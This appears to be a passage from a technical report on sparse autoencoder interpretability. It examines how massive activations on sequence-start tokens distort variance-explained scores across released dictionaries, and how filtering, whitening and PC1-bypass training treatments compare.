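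| Release | Treatment of large activations in the scores | Dictionaries | Range of ratios | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Start, end and padding tokens left out | 6 | 1.015–1.055 | 1.02 |
| OpenAI GPT-2 | Every vector centered and set to length one | 2 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Gemma Scope | Start, end and padding tokens left out | 24 | 1.04–1.56 | 1.05 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Start, end and padding tokens left out | 12 | 1.35–2.20 | 2.10 |
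| Qwen-Scope | None | 6 | 3.99–220 | 98.8 |
| Qwen-Scope | Norms above ten times the median left out | 6 | 1.03–1.09 | 1.03 |

The medians depend heavily on which layers the sample contains. Qwen-Scope's median of 98.8 is the midpoint between two dictionaries for one layer, while the ratios at the other two layers are about 4 and about 200. Gemma Scope's median is 1.05, but eight of its dictionaries, all from the middle layers, have ratios of 1.25 or 1.56. Delisle and Tan's ratio of 1.49 for the released Pythia dictionary is not comparable with these because it comes from the 2,049-token texts discussed above.

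#### Why rescaling works for GPT-2

Delisle and Tan computed the ratio for one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries and got 1.03 on the normalized vectors and 10.9 on the original activations. A ratio of 10.9 implies, by the lower limit given earlier, that PC1 holds at least 91 percent of the variance before rescaling.

The algebra explains why the effect nearly vanishes. Suppose that all vectors have length one and that the ordinary tokens have mean $\mathbf{m}$. Their variance is then $\sigma^2 = 1 - \|\mathbf{m}\|^2$. A high-norm token also has length one after rescaling, so it can be at most $1 + \|\mathbf{m}\|$ away from that mean. The squared distance relative to the ordinary variance therefore has an upper limit:

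$$r = \frac{\Delta^2}{\sigma^2} \le \frac{(1 + \|\mathbf{m}\|)^2}{1 - \|\mathbf{m}\|^2} = \frac{1 + \|\mathbf{m}\|}{1 - \|\mathbf{m}\|}.$$

If $\|\mathbf{m}\|$ is 0.5, $r$ is at most 3. One such token in 128 then adds at most 3/(3 + 128), or 2.3 percent, of the total variance, compared with 87.5 percent in the worked example above. Rescaling helps less when ordinary tokens point in similar directions. With $\|\mathbf{m}\|$ at 0.9, the limit on $r$ rises to 19 and the limit on the share to 13 percent. The measured ratio of 1.03 implies a PC1 share of at least 3 percent, so GPT-2 appears to be a favorable case.

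On normalized vectors, OpenAI's dictionaries with about 32,000 and 128,000 features have total FVUs of 0.177 and 0.146. Delisle and Tan's own GPT-2 dictionaries score better, at 0.0044, but on raw activations. Most of that gap comes from the choice of vectors, since the content FVUs are much closer, at 0.182 and 0.151 for OpenAI's dictionaries and 0.141 for Delisle and Tan's. The layers and the numbers of active features also differ, so even the content scores don't establish which dictionaries are better.

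#### Where leaving out special tokens is enough

In Llama-3.1-8B, the dominant direction comes almost entirely from the BOS token. Without BOS, the PC1 share is 2.9 percent, which predicts a ratio of 1.03. Llama Scope's two dictionaries for layer 16 have a ratio of 1.02.

Scores for the same model show how the choice of tokens can distort a comparison between different groups' dictionaries. Llama Scope's smaller dictionary at layer 16 has a total FVU of 0.371 without special tokens, while Delisle and Tan's own dictionaries for that layer have a total FVU of 0.0083 with BOS included. By these scores, the released dictionary leaves 45 times as much variance unexplained. By content FVU, the scores are 0.378 and 0.255, a factor of 1.5. Much of the remaining difference may come from the number of active features, 32 for the released dictionary and 64 for Delisle and Tan's. They also trained on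 Wikipedia articles, the source of the test text.

#### Where it is not enough

Removing the special tokens still leaves a substantial dominant direction in Gemma models. The ratios for Gemma Scope imply that PC1 holds at least 20 percent of the variance at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 5 percent at layer 6 and 4 percent at layer 22. PC1's share also peaks in the middle layers of Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma-3-1B, the lower limit on its share falls from the 50 percent or more mentioned above to 26 percent at layer 22.

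A rise in the early or middle layers and a decline toward the end would be consistent with massive activations on tokens that the tokenizer does not count as special. But ordinary tokens may also vary along PC1. Delisle and Tan cite Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), who found pairs of frequently active features in Gemma Scope dictionaries that point in opposite directions along PC1. Because coefficients cannot be negative, a dictionary needs two features to represent a coordinate that can be positive or negative. If such features fire on many tokens, a few extreme tokens cannot be the only source of variation along PC1.

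Dropping tokens above a norm cutoff and refitting PC1 would separate these two explanations. If the PC1 share then fell sharply, high-norm tokens would be responsible. Delisle and Tan ran this test for Qwen3-8B but not for Gemma-3-1B. Until someone runs it for Gemma-3-1B, Gemma Scope 2 scores are best read together with content FVU. For example, the layer 7 dictionary with the lowest total error explains 95 percent of the total variance but 89 percent of the content variance.

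### Rankings within a layer and across layers

The 44 dictionaries from OpenAI, Llama Scope and the two Gemma releases cover 13 layers, with two or four dictionaries per layer. Within each layer, the dictionaries rank in the same order by total FVU and by content FVU. The closest pair is at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One dictionary has about 16,000 features, 82 of them active, and a total FVU of 0.206. The other has four times as many features but only 38 active, and a total FVU of 0.213. Their content FVUs are 0.257 and 0.265, so even this difference of 3 percent remains after PC1 is removed.

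The ratio hardly changes within a layer, as the algebra predicts. It varies by about 0.1 percent in Gemma Scope and about 2 percent in Gemma Scope 2, where it is lower for the dictionaries with about 20 active features than for those with about 60. The sparser dictionaries must therefore make some error along PC1. In one case, at layer 7, this is at least 2 percent of their total error. Errors of that size are too small to change the order here.

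Delisle and Tan removed a direction from these 44 dictionaries' scores rather than excluding more tokens, so this agreement doesn't show whether excluding tokens changes a ranking. The Gemma and Llama scores already excluded the special tokens, and a dictionary that reconstructs BOS badly could well change rank if an evaluator put BOS back.

Comparisons across layers are less stable, as the scores for Gemma-2-9B showed earlier. The gap in total FVU between layers is larger in Gemma-3-1B. With about 61 active features, total FVU is 0.124 at layer 13 and 0.200 at layer 22. Someone choosing a layer by total FVU would strongly prefer layer 13, even though content FVU is the same for both, at 0.273.

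### Qwen-Scope: the same exclusion moves scores both ways

Most of the dictionaries discussed so far reconstruct high-norm tokens well, so leaving those tokens out makes their scores worse. Qwen-Scope is different because its training excluded tokens with extreme norms. Delisle and Tan scored six of its 65,536-feature dictionaries, two for each of three layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. Since the release doesn't include the cutoff, they tried the three described earlier, excluding tokens above 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm, and computed the mean and PC1 from only the remaining tokens.

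The table shows total FVU before and after dropping tokens whose norm is more than five times the median. The last two columns use the identity for total FVU to split the score for all tokens into the part along PC1 and the part outside it.

| Layer | Active features | Total FVU, all tokens | Total FVU, high-norm tokens dropped | Part along PC1 | Part outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50 | 1.021 | 0.240 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
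| 7 | 100 | 1.103 | 0.208 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 50 | 0.225 | 0.329 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 18 | 100 | 0.149 | 0.277 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 50 | 0.074 | 0.284 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.063 | 0.242 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The exclusion removes about 0.8 percent of tokens at each layer, which is close to one token per 128-token text (0.78 percent). This fits the Qwen Team's remark that the outliers occur especially at the first token.

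With 50 active features, scoring only ordinary tokens instead of all tokens improves the score from 1.02 to 0.24 at layer 7, but worsens it from 0.23 to 0.33 at layer 18 and from 0.07 to 0.28 at layer 30. Layer 7 looks worse than useless and layer 30 looks best when all tokens are counted, but layer 7 has the best reconstruction of the three on ordinary tokens.

#### Why the direction changes

Pooled FVU is a weighted average of the groups' FVUs, so dropping a group moves the score away from that group's own FVU. At layers 7 and 18, the high-norm tokens account for about 98 percent or more of the total squared distance from the mean, so the score on all tokens is almost exactly their own FVU. At layer 7 that FVU is far above the ordinary tokens' 0.24, so dropping the high-norm tokens improves the score. Dropping them at layer 18 makes the score worse, because their FVU there is about 0.23,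 below the ordinary tokens' 0.33.

High-norm tokens can hold most of the error even where dropping them worsens the score, as at layer 18. The variance outside PC1 is 0.9 percent of the total there, and the ordinary tokens together can have only slightly more than that. With an FVU of 0.33, they contribute at most about 0.003 to the full score of 0.225. The high-norm tokens therefore hold nearly 99 percent of the squared error. Dropping them worsens the score because their share of the variance is even larger than their share of the error.

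At layer 18, the PC1 share and the fraction of high-norm tokens imply that high-norm tokens are about 116 times as far from the ordinary mean as a typical ordinary token is. An FVU of 0.23 means an error of nearly half that distance, or about 55 times an ordinary token's typical distance from the mean. Readers can't tell from a pooled score of 0.225 that the error is this large.

At layer 30, the high-norm tokens are only about 19 times as far away as ordinary ones. The dictionary leaves only about 0.02 percent of the variance along PC1 unexplained, and ordinary tokens seem to account for nearly all of the remaining error. The high-norm tokens' share of the squared error thus falls from more than 99.9 percent to almost nothing over the three layers, although the exclusion removes about the same fraction of tokens at each layer.

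#### Content FVU at layer 7

When an SAE reconstructs PC1 well, content FVU corrects most of the distortion in total FVU, but at layer 7 it makes the distortion worse. The two dictionaries there have content FVUs of 178 and 243 on all tokens, and score 0.25 and 0.21 without the high-norm tokens.

These numbers are large because the denominator is small. Ordinary tokens are far closer to the mean than high-norm tokens are, and the high-norm tokens vary almost entirely along PC1, so only 0.29 percent of the total variance lies outside PC1. About half or more of the dictionary's error on the high-norm tokens also lies outside PC1. Dividing that error by so little variance gives a content FVU in the hundreds.

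Content FVU should therefore not be the only correction for a dictionary whose training excluded high-norm tokens. It works as intended at layer 30, where the dictionaries reconstruct PC1 well. For the dictionary with 50 active features, content FVU on all tokens is 0.295, close to the total FVU of 0.284 without the high-norm tokens.

#### Why the ranking reverses

Excluding tokens at layer 7 also puts the SAE with 100 active features ahead of the one with 50. Separating the error along PC1 from the rest suggests why. With 100 active features, the error along PC1 is 0.40 instead of 0.50, but the error outside PC1 is 0.70 instead of 0.52. An encoder multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, so a vector 200 times as long gives scores roughly 200 times as large. TopK keeps the highest scores, and each one adds a very long vector to the reconstruction. If training never included such inputs, the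 features did not learn to cancel one another outside PC1. Each additional feature can then reproduce a little more of PC1 while adding a larger error elsewhere. This explanation is inferred from two dictionaries, and Delisle and Tan did not test it.

Going from 50 to 100 active features lowers total FVU on ordinary tokens by a similar amount at all three layers (13 percent at layer 7, 16 percent at layer 18 and 15 percent at layer 30). When high-norm tokens are included, the same change raises total FVU by 8 percent at layer 7 and lowers it by 34 percent at layer 18 and 15 percent at layer 30. The high-norm tokens therefore reverse the effect at layer 7 and more than double it at layer 18.

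#### What the scores imply about the cutoff

The choice of cutoff matters only at layer 30, where 20 times the median norm is too high to remove anything. With that cutoff, total FVU for the SAE with 50 active features stays at 0.07, compared with 0.28 for the two lower cutoffs. Two evaluators who both report that they excluded extreme norms could therefore publish scores that differ by a factor of four.

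The dictionary reconstructs the PC1 part of the high-norm tokens at layer 30 almost perfectly, which suggests that the Qwen Team included at least some of them in training. These tokens have norms between 10 and 20 times the median. If the filter used a fixed multiple of the median norm, the multiple was probably above 10, so it kept these tokens at layer 30 and removed the more extreme ones at layer 7.

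Layer 18 fits this account less well. Its high-norm tokens exceed 20 times the median, but the dictionaries leave only 4 percent of the variance along PC1 unexplained with 50 active features and 1 percent with 100. Some of these tokens may have passed the filter, or the filter may not have used a multiple of the median. Users would learn more from the share of tokens excluded from training at each layer than from the multiple alone, because the same multiple can remove every high-norm token at one layer and none at another.

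### An independent check on the same release

Cagnetta and Acevedo found that high-norm tokens account for essentially all of the error at layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B. Delisle and Tan's scores imply the same at layer 7, where ordinary tokens contribute less than a thousandth of the squared error, and nearly the same at layer 18. The two groups worked independently and used different scores and partly different texts, but both studied Qwen-Scope dictionaries. Their agreement is therefore good evidence about this release but little evidence about whether other dictionaries fail in the same way.

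Cagnetta and Acevedo use a cutoff of 20 times the median squared norm, which is about 4.5 times the median norm. It is easy to confuse with Delisle and Tan's largest cutoff, 20 times the median norm, but is slightly stricter than even their lowest. It should catch the high-norm tokens at layer 30 that their largest cutoff misses.

Their study covered four other models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B with Gemma Scope dictionaries, and Pythia-160M and Llama-3-8B with dictionaries from the research group EleutherAI. The cutoff removed at most 0.4 percent of tokens in every model except Pythia-160M, where it removed up to 0.9 percent. This higher figure fits the earlier estimate that Pythia-160M has more than two high-norm tokens per text.

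Excluding high-norm tokens changed the explained fraction by less than 0.03 in these four models. This may understate the effect of high-norm tokens in the Gemma and Llama models, because Cagnetta and Acevedo discard BOS before applying the cutoff, and BOS accounts for most of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. If their baseline already lacks BOS, the small change reflects only the other high-norm tokens. Pythia-160M has no BOS token by default, so its small change more likely comes from the uncentered score.

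After the exclusions, the explained fraction was above 0.7 at every layer of all five models and above 0.8 at most layers. It was lowest in Llama-3-8B and the second half of Qwen3-8B. Delisle and Tan's filtered scores show a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B, where the dictionaries with 50 active features explained 76 percent of the variance at layer 7, 67 percent at layer 18 and 72 percent at layer 30. These percentages should be somewhat lower than the explained fractions because Delisle and Tan's score is centered. Both groups found fairly good reconstruction of ordinary tokens at layers where the pooled score would suggest complete failure.

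### When the excluded tokens matter to a user

Many uses of a dictionary never depend on how well it reconstructs the first token. *Qwen-Scope* describes steering, in which a user changes a model's behavior by adding a feature's direction to the residual stream:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{d}.$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the original activation, $\mathbf{d}$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The original activation stays in place, so the dictionary's reconstruction error does not enter the model. In another application, the Qwen Team compares benchmarks by recording which features are active on each test question. The team reads the features only at the last token, where these outliers are unlikely to be a problem.

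For such purposes, leaving extreme norms out of training seems reasonable, and a score on ordinary tokens is the relevant one. Averaging feature coefficients over whole texts requires more care. The Qwen Team finds features for steering by comparing each feature's average activation between texts that have some property and texts that do not. If the averages include the first token, its enormous coefficients enter both. They largely cancel when the first token produces nearly the same vector in every text, but a modest difference between the two sets of first tokens could outweigh a real difference in the rest of the text. Skipping the high-norm tokens before averaging avoids this.

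The excluded tokens matter most when a user replaces the model's activations with reconstructions at every position. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, the model would then receive a first-token vector whose error is about as large as the original vector's distance from the mean.

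## Training experiments: filtering, rescaling or separating the large activations

The Qwen-Scope scores cannot show how the same dictionaries would have done if training had included the extreme norms. That takes SAEs that differ in one respect only. Delisle and Tan trained such sets for four models, with the settings described earlier and three random seeds per treatment. Every SAE subtracts the mean activation. Beyond that, they compared five treatments:

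- Norm filtering drops every training token that is more than ten times the median distance from the mean.
- Unit-norm scaling divides each centered activation by its length and stores the length.
- Coordinate normalization also subtracts the average of the vector's own entries and stores that number too.
- Whitening rescales the principal directions, with the small constant $\eta$ described earlier.
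- PC1 bypass removes the PC1 part before training and adds it back afterwards.

They reversed each transformation before scoring, so all errors are in the model's units. The table gives total FVU and then content FVU on all tokens of 64 validation sequences. The bypass SAEs have 63 active features plus the PC1 coefficient, to match the 64 active features of the untreated SAEs.

| Treatment | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
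|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0043 / 0.137 | 0.0091 / 0.221 | 0.00040 / 0.323 | 0.044 / 0.198 |
| Norm filtering | 3.53 / 76.9 | 0.080 / 1.85 | 0.32 / 253 | 6.44 / 24.3 |
| Unit-norm scaling | 0.0044 / 0.138 | 0.0091 / 0.222 | not run | not run |
| Coordinate normalization | 0.0044 / 0.138 | 0.0091 / 0.222 | 0.00059 / 0.474 | 0.043 / 0.195 |
| Whitening | 0.0049 / 0.134 | 0.0095 / 0.218 | 0.00096 / 0.196 | 0.049 / 0.200 |
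| PC1 bypass | 0.0043 / 0.134 | 0.0090 / 0.219 | 0.00025 / 0.202 | 0.043 / 0.195 |

### Leaving high-norm tokens out of training

Norm filtering is the simplest treatment, because it needs only a cutoff and adds nothing to the SAE, but it gives by far the worst score when all tokens are included. GPT-2's total FVU rises from 0.0043 to 3.53, whereas an SAE that always returned the mean would score 1. Since the first tokens hold nearly all of the variance, the error on them must be almost twice their distance from the mean.

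Most of the filtered SAEs' error lies outside PC1. In GPT-2, about 1.1 of the 3.53 lies along PC1 and 2.4 outside it. In Gemma-2-2B, the split is 1.0 and 5.4. In Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, at least 95 percent of the error is outside PC1, so the SAEs reproduce the component along PC1 fairly well but add large errors in other directions. Qwen-Scope's dictionaries for layer 7 failed in a similar way, but in this experiment filtering is the only difference between the filtered and untreated SAEs.

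Seemingly unrelated details affect how badly an SAE handles tokens excluded from its training. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a post by chanind-goodfire from the interpretability company Goodfire, tests how few bits per number SAE training needs. It leaves first positions and special tokens out of every training run, then uses sequence-start tokens as a stress test. The main runs used one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, with 32,768 features and 500 million tokens.

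Using low precision for the weights or matrix multiplications did little harm. But using 8 bits for Adam's optimizer state (the running averages it keeps for every parameter) multiplied the error on sequence-start tokens by 23.5 in Gemma and by 5.6 in Qwen, compared with full precision. On the kinds of token that Gemma's SAE was trained on, explained variance fell only from 0.815 to 0.806.

The damage also didn't show up in a probing benchmark of 113 classification tasks, which tests how well one, two or five features predict a label. In Gemma, the average score fell by 0.0027, less than the 0.0056 difference between full-precision runs with different seeds. Three of the training runs for each setting used the same seeds, data and width, so the comparison is fair. The benchmark mostly averages over ordinary tokens, and the failing tokens are a fraction of a percent of the text.

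Unfamiliarity alone does not make tokens fail. One excluded class has activations with smaller norms than those of ordinary tokens, and its error stayed between 0.94 and 1.24 times the full-precision error in all eleven precision settings. This may be because a small error in an encoder weight changes a feature's score in proportion to the input's norm. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that tiny updates are preserved on average, reduced Gemma's penalty from 23.5 to 2.1.

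Even at full precision, a larger dictionary did worse on the excluded tokens. When chanind-goodfire raised the number of features from 32,768 to 131,072, the SAE's error on the excluded tokens went from 2.8 to 17.3 times its error on ordinary tokens. A team that filters its training data and then enlarges the dictionary could therefore report a better score while its SAE gets worse at reconstructing the starts of sequences.

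### Training on more sequence starts

Training data can also contain more high-norm tokens than usual. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) train SAEs for instruct models, which are fine-tuned to follow instructions and receive text in a chat template full of special tokens. Researchers usually join documents and cut the result into blocks of equal length, here 2,048 tokens, so attention carries information from one document into the next, unrelated one. Their method, FAST, instead runs each conversation through the model separately.

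FAST reached a log-scaled MSE of 0.6468, against 5.1985 for a baseline trained on blocks. If the logarithms are natural, the baseline's error is about 95 times as large. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing unrelated context, which, according to their analysis, adds noise to the gradient.

High-norm tokens could also explain the difference between the two methods. Both used 40.96 million training tokens, which gives 20,000 first positions when split into blocks of 2,048. FAST probably includes many more, because 96.6 percent of the conversations are no longer than 2,048 tokens. An SAE trained on more first tokens should reconstruct them better, and MSE weights those tokens heavily. Li and colleagues also average the error within each conversation before averaging over conversations, so a first token counts for more when the conversation is short.

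The FAST paper reports a separate MSE for special tokens, which is more useful in chat data than in plain text because a chat template normally opens with a special token. The high-norm first position is therefore included even in Qwen models, which have no BOS token. But the group also contains the markers between turns, whose norms may be ordinary. Splitting the errors by norm would help show how much of FAST's advantage comes from the first position and how much from cleaner context.

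### Ordinary tokens and the position of the mean

The argument for norm filtering is that, if sinks supply most of the gradient, an SAE trained without them should fit the ordinary tokens better. Delisle and Tan scored the untreated SAEs and three of the five treatments on tokens below the norm cutoff, about 4,500 per model. The table cells again give total and content FVU. The content scores are more useful here because the total scores still use a mean that includes the high-norm tokens.

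| Treatment | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0944 / 0.136 | 0.129 / 0.229 | 0.0135 / 0.278 | 0.174 / 0.198 |
| Norm filtering | 0.0930 / 0.134 | 0.128 / 0.228 | 0.0167 / 0.343 | 0.172 / 0.195 |
| Whitening | 0.1067 / 0.134 | 0.133 / 0.227 | 0.0114 / 0.228 | 0.194 / 0.200 |
| PC1 bypass | 0.0932 / 0.134 | 0.128 / 0.227 | 0.0115 / 0.236 | 0.172 / 0.196 |

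Filtering lowers content FVU by at most 1.5 percent in three of the models, which is hardly a gain on so few tokens. The sinks' large share of the gradient evidently does little damage to the rest of the dictionary in those models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, filtering raises content FVU by 23 percent on ordinary tokens, which it is meant to help.

The position of the mean may be part of the reason. As estimated earlier, Qwen's high-norm tokens pull the overall mean away from the center of the ordinary tokens by about four times their typical spread. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, explain how such an offset can put features out of use. Before training, a feature with encoder direction $\mathbf{w}_i$ has the score

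$$\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{w}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}),$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is now the mean of the vectors that the encoder receives. The first term is the same for every token and only the second depends on the text. If the first term is large and negative, no token can make the score positive, so the feature never fires and gets no gradient. The ratio that matters is $\gamma = \|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|/\|\boldsymbol{\sigma}\|$, the length of the mean divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations.

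For random encoder directions, both terms are approximately normally distributed. Over 100,000 tokens, the largest value of the second term is about $C = 4.26$ standard deviations. Simon and colleagues derive two rates from this:

$$P(\text{never positive}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $n$ is the number of features, and $t_k$ is the value that a fraction $k/n$ of a normal distribution exceeds. The second formula is accurate only when $\gamma$ is above about 3. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, including language, vision, protein and genomic models, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of dead features was 0.82 for the first kind of death and 0.89 for the second.

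The remedy is to subtract the mean before training. At initialization, this lowered the share of dead features from 83 percent to nearly zero in the protein model ESM3 and from 98 to under 5 percent in AlphaFold3. Training alone works poorly because the SAE's offset moves toward the mean in small steps. In synthetic data with a large enough $\gamma$, 75 to 90 percent of features were still dead after two million steps.

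Simon and colleagues study outlier dimensions, which are large at every token. Before computing $\gamma$ for a real model, they standardize each token separately so that a few enormous vectors cannot dominate it. They could train SAEs with no dead features on all of their language models. But massive activations can create the same geometry indirectly. An SAE that subtracts the mean of all tokens leaves Qwen's ordinary tokens with a shared offset, and their scores in the table imply a $\gamma$ of about 4.4. With 64 of 14,336 features active, the formulas predict that at initialization about 17 percent of features never score above zero on an ordinary token, and about 95 percent never reach the top 64. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, the same calculation gives a $\gamma$ below 1, which is too small for either effect to matter much.

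Counts of features in regular use fit this account. Delisle and Tan call a feature alive if it fires on more than about one token in a thousand. In one untreated Qwen dictionary, 5,098 of 14,336 features were alive. With PC1 bypass, which removes both the offset and the sinks' direction, 7,638 were alive. In GPT-2, where nearly all features were already alive, the count rose from 2,962 to 3,070 of 3,072.

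The offset cannot fully explain why filtering does harm, because an untreated SAE has the same offset. However, the high-norm tokens lie on the other side of the mean from ordinary tokens, and may give gradient to features that ordinary tokens never activate. Delisle and Tan do not mention recomputing the mean after filtering. If they kept the old one, the obvious next test is to train on filtered data with a new mean. Recomputing the mean after filtering is good practice in any case.

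### Rescaling each token

Unit-norm scaling, which divides each vector by its length, keeps every token in training but gives long and short vectors similar weight. It did not help in GPT-2 or Pythia-1.4B, where it raised content FVU by 1.1 percent and less than 0.1 percent respectively, even though it stores an extra number for each token. Coordinate normalization was slightly worse in both models and slightly better than no treatment in Gemma. Combining coordinate normalization with bypass gave GPT-2 a content FVU of 0.147, worse than either treatment alone.

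In Qwen, coordinate normalization raised total and content FVU by 47 percent. This increase may come entirely from high-norm tokens. With normalization, the SAE is trained to minimize relative errors, and reversing the normalization multiplies each error by the token's original length. Given the distances estimated earlier, a rise in the relative error on high-norm tokens from 1.0 to 1.6 percent would account for the entire increase. Delisle and Tan don't report scores on ordinary tokens for this treatment, so its effect on those tokens is unknown.

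#### Cosine scores

A less drastic change leaves the input and output alone and removes length from the feature scores. *Size Doesn't Matter*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), replaces the usual inner product with

$$s_i = e^{b}\,\|\mathbf{x}_c\|^{a}\cos(\mathbf{x}_c, \mathbf{w}_i) + c_i,$$

where $\mathbf{x}_c$ is the centered activation, $c_i$ is a learned offset, and $a$ and $b$ are learned numbers. With $a = 1$, the score is an ordinary inner product up to a constant factor. With $a = 0$, only direction matters. Training starts at zero and can move $a$ freely. On layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, a single shared $a$ settled near 0.26. When every feature had its own exponent, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

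As with weighting tokens equally, the argument for this change is that later blocks read the residual stream only after normalization. Sun and colleagues (2026) prove that normalization confines even the largest activations to a bounded range. *Size Doesn't Matter* reports that swapping the directions of random pairs of activations changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping their lengths.

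Large differences in vector length could be especially harmful under BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the highest scores across a whole batch instead of a fixed number per token. With an average of 80 active features per token, it keeps 327,680 scores in a batch of 4,096 tokens. In an autoencoder with 65,536 features, about half have a positive score on any token at the start of training. Ten tokens with vectors a hundred times as long as the rest could therefore account for nearly all the scores kept in the batch.

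The ICML abstract of *Size Doesn't Matter* attributes the problem to this competition between tokens, but the full paper says that competition amplifies the problem and the inner product itself causes it. Its evidence is that cosine scoring also helped with ordinary TopK, where tokens do not compete. But a token's length multiplies all its inner products by the same factor, so it hardly affects which features rank highest for that token. The gain with TopK probably comes from something else, such as the lengths of the encoder rows, which the cosine encoder fixes at one.

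At the same explained variance of 0.77, cosine scoring gave much better single-feature probes, which look for the one feature that best predicts a label such as the language of a text. With separate exponents, average accuracy over eight datasets rose from 66.7 to 81.3 percent, and the standard dictionary was better only on sentiment. The gain was 3.4 points in Gemma-2-2B, and the advantage disappeared at deep layers of three models that use a different form of normalization, including two Pythia models.

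It is uncertain how much of this comes from massive activations. The paper divides tokens into quarters by norm and compares them, while the high-norm tokens in this report are about 1 percent of tokens. It matched features between the two dictionaries and found 55,789 in the standard one without a counterpart in the other. These features had 86 percent of their activations on tokens in the top quarter, which could reflect moderate differences in norm among ordinary tokens.

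The strongly negative score for the top quarter points more clearly to extreme tokens. The standard SAE's variance explained there was −184, and its reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the inputs. Different denominators alone cannot reconcile this with a pooled score of 0.77 on the same tokens. With a pooled FVU of 0.23, the variance within the top quarter would have to be at most 0.5 percent of the overall variance, so the longest quarter of the vectors would be almost identical. It would explain both numbers if a few sinks were included in the quartile scores but not the pooled one, especially if training had excluded them too.

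A cosine encoder limits such failures. If a vector is 100 times as long as usual, an inner product is 100 times as large, but the cosine encoder's score with $a = 0.26$ grows only by a factor of about 3.3. The reconstruction of a sink is likely to be too short instead of far too long, and its FVU should stay near one, although the SAE still does not preserve the sink.

#### Changing the loss instead

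Reweighting the loss addresses the unequal gradients derived earlier more directly than filtering does. *Size Doesn't Matter* tested this by rescaling the standard SAE's loss so that tokens with different norms had equal gradients. This closed only 1.9 to 6.8 percent of the gap in probing accuracy. Together with the small gains from filtering, this result suggests that unequal gradients are not the main way high-norm tokens harm the rest of the dictionary. The test measured probing, not reconstruction, so reweighting might still improve content FVU.

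### Whitening and the disagreement between scores

In Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening reduces content FVU by 39 percent, the best result of any treatment. But it raises total FVU to 2.4 times its original value, a worse result than every other treatment except norm filtering. PC1 bypass reduces both scores by about 38 percent.

About three quarters of the whitened SAE's total error lies along PC1. Whitening shrinks that direction during training, so a modest error there adds little to the training loss, but reversing the transformation enlarges it. On ordinary tokens, total FVU improves by 16 percent and content FVU by 18 percent, so the extra error along PC1 must be on the high-norm tokens. If all of it is there, it amounts to about 3 percent of their distance from the ordinary tokens. The language model's loss with these reconstructions was also about as low as with bypass, which supports judging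 this SAE by content FVU rather than total FVU.

In Qwen, whitening and bypass are more similar than their definitions suggest. The constant $\eta$, which Delisle and Tan tie to the variance along PC1, is about 420 in this model, while the average variance of the other directions is only about 1.3. For most directions, $\eta$ therefore determines the scaling, so whitening leaves their relative sizes nearly unchanged. It mainly reduces PC1's share of the variance, from 99.9 percent to roughly 10 percent.

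Elsewhere the benefit is small or absent. Content FVU on all tokens falls by less than 2 percent in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B and rises by 1 percent in Gemma-2-2B, while total FVU rises in all three. Whitening may have other advantages. Delisle and Tan cite Saraswatula and Klindt (2025), who found that whitening improved sparse probing but worsened reconstruction. Simon and colleagues found that whitening eliminated the feature death that remained after mean-centering in some layers, where a few directions held most of the variance.

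### Training without PC1

PC1 bypass is the only treatment that lowered both scores in all four models. It works in five steps:

1. Compute the mean activation $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ on the training data and subtract it.
2. Find the PC1 direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ from 50,000 of the centered activations.
3. Compute each token's coordinate along PC1, $p_t = \mathbf{v}_1^\top(\mathbf{x}_t - \boldsymbol{\mu})$, and subtract $p_t\mathbf{v}_1$.
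4. Train the SAE on what remains.
5. Add the removed part and the mean back to the output.

With $\mathbf{z}_t$ as the coefficients that the SAE computes from the remaining activation, the full reconstruction is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{b} + D\mathbf{z}_t + p_t\mathbf{v}_1.$$

The drawback of bypass is that it adds one number per token, which is nonzero almost everywhere and belongs to no learned feature. The SAE's features no longer capture whatever the model encodes along PC1. Total FVU also becomes nearly useless as a test of the dictionary, since the part along PC1 comes straight from the input, so content FVU is the score to compare.

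Content FVU on 200,000 test tokens fell in all nine models that Delisle and Tan tested. It fell by 33.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B and 4.9 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 0.8 to 2.2 percent in the other seven. Those seven included models with PC1 shares above 95 percent, so a large PC1 share distorts the score far more than it harms the dictionary.

These SAEs had 64 active features plus the PC1 coefficient, one more number than the untreated SAEs had. To check whether the extra number explained the gain, Delisle and Tan retrained four models with 63 active features.

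| Model | Untreated, 64 | Bypass, 63 + 1 | Bypass, 64 + 1 | Gain kept with 63 + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1406 | 0.1382 | 0.1375 | 75% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.2264 | 0.2236 | 0.2230 | 80% |
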